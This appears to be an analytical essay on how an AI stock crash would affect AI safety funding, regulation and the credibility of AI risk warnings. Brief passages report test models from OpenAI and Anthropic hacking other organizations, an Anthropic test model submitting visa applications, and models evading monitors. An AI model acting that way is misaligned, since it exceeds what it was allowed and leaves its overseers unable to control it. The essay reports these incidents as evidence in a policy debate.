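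Open Philanthropy's own capital had also fallen that year, partly because Meta's shares had dropped, so two of the field's main sources of money shrank at the same time. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in this area for a month or two. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited people who had lost FTX money to apply, but it judged their applications by its usual standard. It then raised that standard, and only about 55% of the money it had granted in the previous 18 months would have met the new one.

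Small grants for independent researchers were affected longest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in them, had made about $10 million in grants in the year before. Comments on *EA Funds organisational update* put its expected donations for the next year at $2.4 million. With help from Open Philanthropy, it still granted $6.7 million in 2023. By 2025 its recorded grants had fallen to $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026.

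The larger funders recovered faster. Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its annual giving across all causes in two years, to more than $750 million in 2023. Its AI safety spending rose to $64 million in 2024, and the whole field grew severalfold in 2025.

That recovery is a poor guide to an AI bust because rising technology shares helped pay for it. Meta's share price nearly tripled in 2023. After an AI bust, donors would be waiting for the same shares that had just crashed to recover. A bust would be less harmful in one respect, since recipients wouldn't have to repay gifts from honest donors. Jeff Kaufman, a donor and biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, makes this point about Anthropic employees' shares.

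### Mission hedging and the opposite bet

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means owning assets that pay most when a cause most needs money. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and these donors have more to spend on it. They have less money if AI stalls, but the problem is then less urgent.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. An AI-heavy portfolio pays $160 million if progress is fast and $40 million if it is slow. The opposite portfolio pays $40 million if progress is fast and $160 million if it is slow, so both average $100 million. If a dollar does twice as much good when progress is fast, the AI-heavy portfolio does 50% more good on average than the opposite one. If a dollar instead does twice as much good when progress is slow, the opposite portfolio does 50% more good on average.

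Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to Todd, argued for the opposite portfolio, saying that someone pessimistic about alignment should plan for the worlds where success is still possible, which are mostly worlds with a crash and longer timelines. The need for sequential experiments also supports this portfolio, because such experiments need time more than money. However, if AI progresses quickly, donors may be able to buy large amounts of AI research labour, which would make late donations far more useful than donations are today.

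The bigger weakness of mission hedging is that share prices can fall without AI slowing down. In the share-price fall scenario, advanced AI is not delayed at all, yet a donor who hedged loses a large part of the budget. In the credit bust, the same donor loses even more, and advanced AI is delayed by four months at most. The hedge works as intended only in the spending collapse.

Owning AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, compared these donors to climate campaigners who invest in oil and suspected that they would avoid supporting anything that hurt the companies, such as a pause in AI development. Moving the shares into a charitable fund would remove the personal profit, but Colbourn thought the hope of giving away a billion dollars would still bias them.

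Todd shared the worry but thought selling AI shares would cost too much. If AI transformed the economy, those shares could outperform a broad index by a factor of ten or more, so a donor who held the index instead would give up over 90% of the money they could have had. Selling also would not fully protect budgets, since other investments would probably fall in the same crash.

Organizations have dealt with the conflict in different ways. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Coefficient now by default gives any shares it receives from investing in AI safety companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. If those companies do well, the gains therefore go to malaria prevention rather than AI safety.

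### A grant-maker's budget in each test case

A grant-maker's money may go further in a bust, because laid-off researchers are easier to hire and cheaper chips help academics who can rarely afford large experiments. The size of the benefit depends on the kind of bust. In a credit bust, Google and Meta would still be hiring and compute would stay expensive. Only a collapse in AI spending would lower both researchers' pay and the price of renting compute.

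The speed of funding matters too, because a laid-off researcher may need a new job within weeks, especially if their visa depends on an employer. BlueDot Impact, a training charity, takes 12 days on average to decide on grants for people moving into safety work. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, says it takes six to eight weeks.

The example is a grant-maker with $1.25 billion that spends 8% of it, or $100 million, each year. AI shares make up 60% of its investments. It spends 70% of its grants on people and 30% on compute. Pay drops by 10% in a credit bust and 25% in a spending collapse. In the spending collapse, the rent for an H100 chip also falls from $2.35 to $1.01 an hour. The last two columns show the research that each year's grants would buy, valued at today's prices. The reserve is $200 million in cash, or two years of grants, set aside before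 the bust.

| Case | Fall in AI shares / other assets | Grants a year without a reserve | Research bought without a reserve | Research bought with a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-price fall | 50% / 10% | $66M | $66M | $100M |
| Credit bust | 60% / 20% | $56M | $60M | $108M |
| Spending collapse | 75% / 30% | $43M | $70M | $163M |

Without a reserve, a spending collapse cuts grants by 57% but research by only 30%, because research costs also fall. With a reserve, the grant-maker can buy 63% more research than during the boom, when the delay to advanced AI is longest. The share-price fall does the most harm relative to the time gained, because it doesn't delay advanced AI and reduces research costs little or not at all.

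If every funder lost 57% of its budget, the field would have about $800 million a year, 40% more than it had in 2025. The cuts would mainly hurt organisations that hired in 2026 expecting the funding to continue.

The reserve doesn't reduce later grants, because the cash doesn't lose value in the crash. With or without the reserve, the third-year budget would be $55 million, $47 million or $36 million in the three cases if prices stayed low, and $84 million if they recovered fully.

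If there were no crash, and AI shares doubled while other assets rose 10%, keeping $200 million in cash would forgo $128 million in gains. In a spending collapse, the reserve would buy $186 million more research over two years. With only these two possible outcomes, the reserve would be worthwhile if the chance of a collapse were above 41%. But an extra dollar probably achieves less in a boom, when the best projects already have funding. If it achieved half as much, the chance would need to be above only 26%.

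## Judging whether governments would regulate more or less

A weakened industry might be easier to regulate. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organizer who posts as Remmelt, has argued since 2024 that the months after an AI crash would be the best chance to impose binding limits on AI companies. He expects that executives short of money would lose political influence, journalists would turn against companies they used to admire, and the public would be angry about wasted money and careless products. In 2024 he listed laws that environmentalists, artists, exploited workers and safety advocates could all support, including limits on compute, bans on scraping people's data and liability for harmful products.

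Remmelt would rather prepare for a crash than for a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public. Nobody knows when such an accident will come, and if one were frightening enough to convince people, AI would already be very dangerous. The industry might also survive it by promising safer versions.

But he thinks the AI safety community would waste the opportunity. It has few people who can build alliances among groups that distrust one another, and no training in civil disobedience. He therefore wants donors to fund a separate movement. He also concedes that rules aimed at very powerful AI would be harder to pass after a crash, because fewer people would believe that such AI was possible.

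The claim that struggling companies lobby less is the weakest part of the argument. Lobbying costs very little compared with computing. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with just over $100 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every day in the third quarter of 2026. A company that needs a rescue also has more reason to lobby than a healthy one. The cryptocurrency industry crashed in 2022 but spent huge sums on the 2024 elections. Many of the same people now run the AI industry's fund, according to The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026).

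Karthik Tadepalli, replying to Remmelt in 2025, expected the US government to prop up AI companies, partly because of competition from China. Remmelt said he would change his mind if the military ramped up its contracts, or if public money reached the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, a 2022 law supporting American chipmaking. The government has since moved in the direction Tadepalli predicted. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers and help with sales abroad.

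### Protecting growth

A government facing a recession usually wants companies to start spending again. Baker estimates that the AI boom drives close to $1 trillion of investment a year, or 3% of US output, and that a stock market crash could destroy $30 trillion to $40 trillion of wealth. Households spend about 3 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. The lost investment and consumption would together come to about 6% of output, although imports would absorb some of the fall. In a slump that deep, a government would see a new licence for training large models as an obstacle to recovery.

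AI companies employ too few people to make the usual argument about jobs. The Open Markets Institute points out that Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had in 2008, and OpenAI has about 4,000. But the companies' troubles could still hurt others. Dayen (2026) writes in *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker* that Anthropic plans to pay Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom about $500 billion over the next decade, so its failure would hurt some of the most valuable companies in the stock market. Local governments depend on the industry too. Loudoun County in Virginia collects $1.4 billion a year in taxes from data centers.

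Fear of losing to China already weakens AI rules while investment is plentiful. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on advanced AI because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). The draft gave the government 90 days to examine new models before their release. The version he signed in June gives it up to 30 days, and participation is voluntary for companies. Investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, was among those who had objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

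In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive by lightening their regulatory burden, but the technical standards they needed in order to comply were also late. It did not propose delaying the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk, which fall on companies that develop general-purpose models and had applied since August 2025.

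The argument behind both decisions succeeded during a boom, and a recession caused by a bust would strengthen it. A bust might also weaken it in one way, because people who have stopped believing in the technology would see a race with China as less urgent.

### What earlier crashes produced

Falling share prices alone did not bring new rules after the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq had lost more than 70% of its value by September 2001, but Congress had passed no major reform. Then Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in off-the-books partnerships, filed for bankruptcy that December. A Senate committee approved a bill by Paul Sarbanes the following June, and a week later the telecom company WorldCom admitted to disguising $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed the final Sarbanes-Oxley Act 99–0, and President Bush signed it on 30 July 2002. The Act requires chief executives to certify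 their companies' accounts and bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created a board to oversee auditors.

Congress took much longer after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act with only three Republican votes in each chamber, and President Obama signed it in July 2010. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) that the Act's new consumer protection bureau succeeded partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed one before the crisis. He says many bigger ideas, such as banking at post offices, arrived roughly five years too late. The Open Markets Institute adds that lawmakers weakened the Act before passing it and that both Trump administrations have curtailed it since.

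The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 offers a useful comparison, because it was followed by different results in the EU and the US. EU negotiators had already agreed on a regulation for crypto markets, and the EU adopted it in May 2023. In the US, the most advanced Senate bill had FTX's support, and it stalled. Congress passed its first major crypto law in July 2025, on terms the industry had lobbied for. The EU would probably have adopted its regulation without the scandal, so the case mostly shows that a scandal achieves little when lawmakers have no usable draft.

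| Crisis | Law | Months to law | Visible wrongdoing | Usable draft | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 | False accounts at famous companies | Yes | Executives and auditors |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 | Reckless lending, few prosecutions | For the consumer bureau | Banks, then the politicians who rescued them |
| FTX, 2022 (EU) | Crypto markets regulation | 6 | Fraud | Yes, already agreed | Crypto firms |
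| FTX, 2022 (US) | Stablecoin law | 32 | Fraud | Only one that FTX supported | Mainly FTX's founder |

Who was blamed affected what each law covered. Sarbanes-Oxley regulates accounts and auditors because Congress blamed accountants and executives. After an AI bust, blame would most obviously fall on lenders, neoclouds and executives who oversold their products. Fraud in the AI commitments that companies keep off their books could lead to a strict law within months, but that law would regulate accounting rather than AI safety.

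A law that took 22 months would pass ten months after a one-year credit bust ended, and two months before the end of a two-year spending collapse. Public anger can outlast a slump, as it did in 2010, a year after the recession ended. But after a law passes, agencies still have to write the detailed rules. Regulators finished Dodd-Frank's limits on banks' own trading in December 2013, more than five years after Lehman failed.

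### The terms of a rescue

Rescuing a company gives a government more power over it than almost any law does, but the US used little of that power when it rescued the banks in 2008. The rescue law banned new "golden parachutes" (large payments to departing executives) but let executives collect those already in their contracts. According to the Open Markets Institute, Citigroup received nearly half a trillion dollars in support, much of it without conditions.

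Carmakers accepted tougher terms because the government was the only lender willing to see them through bankruptcy. General Motors and Chrysler received about $80 billion in total, and each sold its main business to a new company within about six weeks of filing for bankruptcy. The US Treasury took roughly 61% of the new General Motors. The Italian carmaker Fiat got 20% of Chrysler and could earn more shares by meeting targets, including building a car in the US that could travel 40 miles on a gallon of petrol. A government could similarly require the buyer of an AI lab to earn its shares by passing outside safety tests.

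Current proposals mostly aim to prevent a rescue. On 29 October 2026, Greg Casar, Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against emergency loans, capital or golden parachutes for insolvent AI companies (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). They want to spend the money on jobs, unemployment insurance and housing assistance instead. The resolution isn't binding, but the idea also has support on the right. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to embrace it, and Quartz reported that the White House had also ruled out a bailout.

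Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets Institute's report, expects the companies to seek hidden help instead. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he says regulators would be giving a bailout if they let a giant buy a struggling rival when competition law would normally block the purchase. Government contracts at generous prices could serve the same purpose. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) criticize a bipartisan bill on building permits on similar grounds. Scherer thinks the Treasury and the Federal Reserve could delay a crash by a few months, or perhaps a year or two, before needing help from Congress. Lawmakers would then have a chance to set conditions.

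Refusing any rescue has a safety drawback that these proposals don't address. Scherer argues that a technology company can go through ordinary bankruptcy because it doesn't hold people's bank deposits. He is right that such a bankruptcy wouldn't threaten the financial system, but a lab's safety commitments are weakest in bankruptcy, because a buyer of its models need not adopt them. The Future of Life Institute, which grades labs on safety, endorsed the House resolution, but the resolution's demands don't cover what should happen to a failed lab's models.

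The carmakers' bankruptcies suggest a compromise. The government could let shareholders lose everything, then lend the lab enough to keep operating in bankruptcy. The loan would require any buyer to adopt the lab's safety framework, keep its outside evaluators and secure its models. Congress would need to draft those terms before a crash, because a lender with six weeks to close a sale will mostly care about price.

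### Rules in late 2026

The US government's main step on frontier AI this year came after alarming behaviour by AI, while investors were still funding AI generously. In an August letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked the House to question AI executives, saying that test models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organizations. Seven weeks later, companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the accord's task force took its first action in October, after a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. If incidents like these lead to rules on dangerous AI, a bust that slowed development could reduce the pressure to regulate, unless cuts to testing caused more incidents.

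The Accord is voluntary, so companies could easily abandon it in a bust. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides the safety teams, auditors and minimum standards, the companies promised to publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon, two likely buyers of a failed lab, are not among the six signatories. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding, which would matter more than any of these dates.

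Data centers already face firmer limits after November's local votes against them. A bust could weaken local opposition by leaving fewer projects to fight, but it could also give opponents a new cause. Scherer warns that if data centers close, households could end up paying for the power plants and lines that utilities built to supply them. Some towns would fight over those bills, while others would offer bigger tax breaks to attract companies still building. Missouri already waives state and local sales taxes for a data center that costs $25 million and creates ten jobs.

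Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now* summarizes Ramzanali's proposals, which show what reformers have already prepared. The table also includes local limits and a rule aimed directly at frontier models, and estimates how much each policy would reduce catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Would a bust help it pass? | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
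| Disclosure of AI debts, and a ban on chipmakers and others investing in their own customers | Yes, especially after a fraud | Small, by slowing the next boom |
| Ban on using personal data to set individual prices or wages | Somewhat | Almost none, though it would reduce everyday harm |
| Local limits on data centers | Uncertain, with fewer projects to oppose | Some delay, unless the building moves elsewhere |
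| Public cloud built from failed data centers | Yes, because the sites would be cheap | Mixed, since it helps safety researchers and other developers |
| Separate ownership of AI models and data centers | Somewhat | Moderate, because a separate owner could report how a lab uses its chips |
| New regulator for digital companies | Somewhat | Large only with power over dangerous models |
| Required safety tests before the release of frontier models | Probably not | Large |

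Most people preparing for a crash are not mainly worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Scherer titled one essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, and Ramzanali's list contains no safety tests for frontier models. *The Great American AI Act*, a House draft from the office of Rep. Obernolte, does mention catastrophic risks, but a financial crash would give its supporters no new argument. To act on those risks, lawmakers would also have to believe experts whose predictions had just started to look exaggerated.

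A share-price fall would change regulation little. A credit bust would probably bring the most new regulation, because neocloud failures would prompt investigations and anger lenders while the wider economy stayed healthy enough for Congress to risk offending the industry. Most of the new regulation would concern finance, and relaxing merger rules for companies that rescue failed firms could offset some of the benefit. A spending collapse would give Congress more time and leverage, but Congress would also have to fight a recession. The collapse would improve oversight of frontier AI mainly if lawmakers had already written safety conditions for a rescue, or if an AI incident happened during the slump.

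## Judging what a bust would do to the credibility of warnings about AI risk

AI companies raise money by telling investors that their systems will soon do much of the work people now do. Warnings about AI depend on the same prediction. The commentator Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reduces the safety case to the claims that AI will become transformative quickly and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. The pitch to investors needs only the first claim, but the warning needs it too, so a crash seems to refute both.

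Yglesias writes that, for an investor, the opposite of the safety view is "it's all a bubble". He finds it a little embarrassing that safety advocates sound so much like AI optimists. The resemblance helps them in a boom, because record share prices seem to confirm their premise that AI will be powerful, but it would hurt their credibility in a crash.

### Why AI policy may be more exposed than AI

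In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anton Leicht expects AI to survive a crash because funders have already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute. He thinks AI policy is more vulnerable because its experts earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than anyone else. If policymakers decide that a bubble has burst, those experts will look wrong even if progress continues.

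Leicht thinks AI investments can fail without the technology failing, because some can pay off only if others don't. Gulf data centers built to serve the whole world will pay off only if most countries don't build their own, and investors have funded both kinds. When one plan wins, investors in the other pull out. The industry also needs government favours such as quick permits, so doubts among officials can frighten investors, whose selling then deepens the officials' doubts.

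He expects a bust to have four consequences. The best-known advocates lose credibility, since policymakers keep old memos and will compare them with events. Policies that favour the industry become harder to defend politically, which strengthens environmentalists, copyright holders and unions. Proposals against catastrophic risks also suffer, because they depend on the boldest forecasts and lack a reliable base of support on either side, as the right dislikes regulation and the left doubts that AI is advancing so fast. Populist attacks on AI become more attractive, because their leaders can dismiss the experts.

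He advises advocates to do nothing. Hedging now would only feed talk of a bubble, and insisting after a bust that they never promised high share prices would sound pedantic. He thinks they should stay out of sight for a while and return when the conversation picks up.

Warnings about AI risk have fared better in the autumn of 2026 than Leicht feared. In early December, with Nvidia's share price far below its October peak, the White House was still setting deadlines for labs to hire outside auditors. That is a mild test, because spending on AI has kept growing and misbehaviour by AI systems has kept the subject in the news. I think staying quiet makes sense for forecasts but not for evidence. A researcher who finds that a model evades its monitors should publish the finding whatever the state of the market, particularly when labs short of cash may be cutting the teams that look for such behaviour.

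### If language models were the bubble

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a late 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, expects that a crash would make talk of AI risk look like hype, that funders and journalists would move on, and that talented young people would avoid the field. It recommends that safety researchers speak up about harm AI already does, such as chatbots manipulating people, because it sees this as the alignment problem on a small scale. It also recommends that they work more closely with people in AI ethics, explain why language models fell short, and criticize anyone who misled the public. The post is harshest about companies that talked up the danger to impress investors, because they weakened a warning that might be true.

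The post's central inference is that if AI is a bubble, language models can't be a quick route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But the post also gives a reason to reject this inference. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so competition could keep prices too low for investors to recover their money, however powerful the technology is.

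A commenter also disputed the claim that scaling had ended. The commenter estimated that models in 2031 could use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as those of late 2025, and that a bust would cut this by at most a factor of three, to roughly 70 to 130 times. The post's writer put the chance of this kind of continued progress at perhaps 20%.

| Premise in late 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
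|---|---|
| Scaling up training had stopped paying off | Overturned in practice, since time horizons have grown faster, though reinforcement learning may explain much of that |
| The best models improved only slowly outside coding | Overturned, most clearly in mathematics |
| AI companies made no profit | Overturned for Anthropic, while OpenAI still burns cash |
| Open models held down what the leaders could charge | Still plausible, with a gap of roughly four to eight months |
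| AI had not caused mass unemployment | Still true |

US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). So the post's commercial doubts have held up better than its technical ones. Its advice to point to present misbehaviour has held up best, because there is now far more of it.

### The accusation that warnings are marketing

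On 9 September 2026 a researcher announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

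Critics saw commercial motives in the warnings. Raphael Kahan (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, accepted that the dangers were real but tied the timing to the labs' need for cash, impatient investors, competition from open models and a chance to hinder rivals. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, noted that Amodei had asked for waivers from competition law, and described them as permission to form a cartel. He also cited a leaked OpenAI presentation, reported by the *Financial Times*, in which the company expected to burn $278 billion by 2030 and to run out of cash in 2028.

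Howell admits that frightening people about your own product is an odd way to prepare for a stock market listing, and explains it as desperation. This explanation makes the accusation hard to test, because critics can call warnings marketing if they raise a company's value and a plea for rescue or protection if they lower it.

Safety advocates have two replies. The first is that many of them bet on AI with their own money. When the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people worried about AI to make predictions that an investor could use, Yglesias replied that their advice had mostly been to buy. They recommended Nvidia, jobs at Anthropic that paid partly in shares, and options that pay out if the whole market rises sharply. This suggests that they believed their own premise, though it also gave them a financial interest in AI's success. The second reply is that the warnings are older than the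 sales pitch. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a year before OpenAI was founded.

The other reply is that slowing down costs the companies money, and share prices on Monday 14 September partly support it. An index of chip companies fell almost 6% that morning, and Nvidia fell more than 3%, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, dropped 10% in Tokyo. But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1% and 2%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these firms could stop building data centers and earn returns on what they already had.

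The pattern doesn't fit well with the accusation that the warnings are advertising, or that they are a bid to shut out rivals. Investors who took them as advertising should have bought chip shares, and a successful bid to shut out rivals should have helped OpenAI's backers. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that a slowdown would let Meta and others catch up. But the warnings explain only part of the fall, because oil was above $108 a barrel that morning and the yield on ten-year government bonds reached 5%.

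The losses didn't last. The chip index rose 3.1% on 17 September, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, and the Nasdaq set a record on 6 October, 24 days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI postponed its listing, and Altman cited the safety situation, but Anthropic went ahead in November. Two months of headlines about extinction evidently hadn't deterred investors, since Anthropic's shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026).

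The critics are right that the labs would benefit from some of the rules they request, and a rule that costs a company money this year can protect it from competitors later. But a lab's motive for warning about a danger doesn't show whether the danger exists. The best answer to the critics is evidence from people who don't profit either way, such as the results of the tests that the British and American governments run on new models.

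### What falling shares reveal about capability

November 2026 offered unusually clear evidence that AI stocks can fall while the technology advances. On Friday 20 November, Nvidia fell 14%, to 47.5% below its price on 6 October (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Just after trading closed, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and it passed several independent checks (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035.

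Anthropic's shares barely moved after hours and fell on the Monday. Chip shares soared that day, but only because Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the chip index rose 14.0% on the Monday and lost 7.9% on the Tuesday. The index was then 33% below its level on 6 October. OpenAI released AI solutions to two famous optimization problems that Tuesday, but Anthropic and Nvidia still fell. Huang's reinstatement had moved prices far more than these major mathematical results did.

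Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, thinks the market was right. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that the method relied on a huge library of machine-checked mathematics, which has no equivalent in business or biology. The result won't help anyone negotiate a contract. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a darker conclusion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, who expects the same methods to work on anything that a computer can test, including the improvement of AI itself. Share prices can't show which of them is right about how far the method will spread.

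The episode is also evidence against the accusation of marketing. According to Alpöge's timeline, the final step of the proof came on 16 November, two days before Anthropic set its share price. A company that wanted to use the proof to sell shares would have had a strong reason to announce it in those two days. The evidence is only modest, because a proof takes time to check and lawyers restrict what a company can say before a listing.

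In an earlier example with invented inputs, a crash raised the chance that AI progress is stalling from 30% to 41%. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if progress continues and zero if it stalls. The crash then lowers the overall risk from 10.5% to 8.9%. Now suppose that a proof like Alpöge's is five times as likely if progress continues as if it stalls. After such a proof, the chance of a stall drops from 41% to 12%, and the risk rises to 13.2%. Someone who took both events into account would be more worried than before the crash.

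Sales figures are a better guide than share prices, but they are mixed. Chip sales in September were 147% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026), and the chip index fell 12% two days after the industry published that figure. But OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months by the end of November, at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its target. Xinhua links the shortfall to a muted response to OpenAI's newest model. That is a warning about OpenAI's business, though customers who switch to a competitor are still buying AI.

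Many users found GPT-5 disappointing when it came out in 2025, and policymakers asked Leicht whether it was a flop. He thought OpenAI had simply given the name to a better product, with no great leap in capability. METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for o3, released less than four months before. That is close to the old trend of doubling every seven months. Doubts about progress spread that summer without a crash, even though AI was improving at about its usual pace. A famous proof that a computer has checked is much harder to explain away, so warnings should keep their credibility through a crash better now than they would have then.

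### Whether the public stops worrying

Public concern about AI doesn't seem to follow share prices. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021, and 38% in December 2022, when the Nasdaq was about a third lower. The figure reached 52% by August 2023, after ChatGPT had spread and share prices had begun to recover. This is weak evidence about an AI bust, because few people blamed AI for the 2022 slump and the question covers jobs and privacy as well as catastrophe.

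November's local votes against data centers came after AI shares had been falling for four weeks. Voters worried mostly about electricity bills and water, and someone who opposes a data center for those reasons may also conclude that warnings of extinction were always hype. Leicht's fear is about officials and journalists, whose interest can fade while the public remains uneasy.

A share-price fall would probably do limited damage to credibility, since new models would keep arriving and people could see AI improving. A credit bust would do more if OpenAI were among the failures, because most people associate it with both the promise of AI and the warnings about it. A spending collapse would do the most damage, because progress would slow and forecasts that had been reasonable would prove too early. Daniel Kokotajlo's July forecast had AI research fully automated at the end of 2028, and a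 collapse would delay that by 17 months, to about May 2030. Critics would have more than a year to say that the prediction had failed, in the period when the extra time was most useful.

### Wording a warning that a crash can't refute

Much of this damage is avoidable if people who warn about AI choose their claims carefully before a crash. A claim about risk should pass these checks:

- It describes what AI systems can do, and never uses a company's value or the size of its investments as proof.
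- Any date comes with its assumption about money. "By 2029 if compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and a year or more later if funding collapses" survives a bust that would sink "by 2029".
- It includes a probability. A 10% chance of disaster is a reason to act, but people who hear only "disaster" will feel deceived when none comes.
- The evidence comes from a test that someone outside the company ran or could repeat.
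- The speaker discloses any shares, salary or grants that depend on AI companies.
- It names in advance a result that would count against it.

The warning "Investors are putting trillions into AI because it will soon outthink us" fails all of them. A better version would start with Kimi K3's successful attack on a simulated company network in the British and American tests, then add that stronger models are likely within a year or two at current rates of spending, and later if the money runs out.

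Leicht would object that such caution comes too late and only gives sceptics something to quote. That may be true of people whose bold forecasts are already on record, but anyone making a new claim can still word it carefully. The last check matters most, because people can also word a claim so carefully that no evidence could prove it wrong. If METR's time horizons stayed flat for a year while the labs' research compute kept growing, that should count heavily against predictions of imminent superhuman AI, regardless of share prices.
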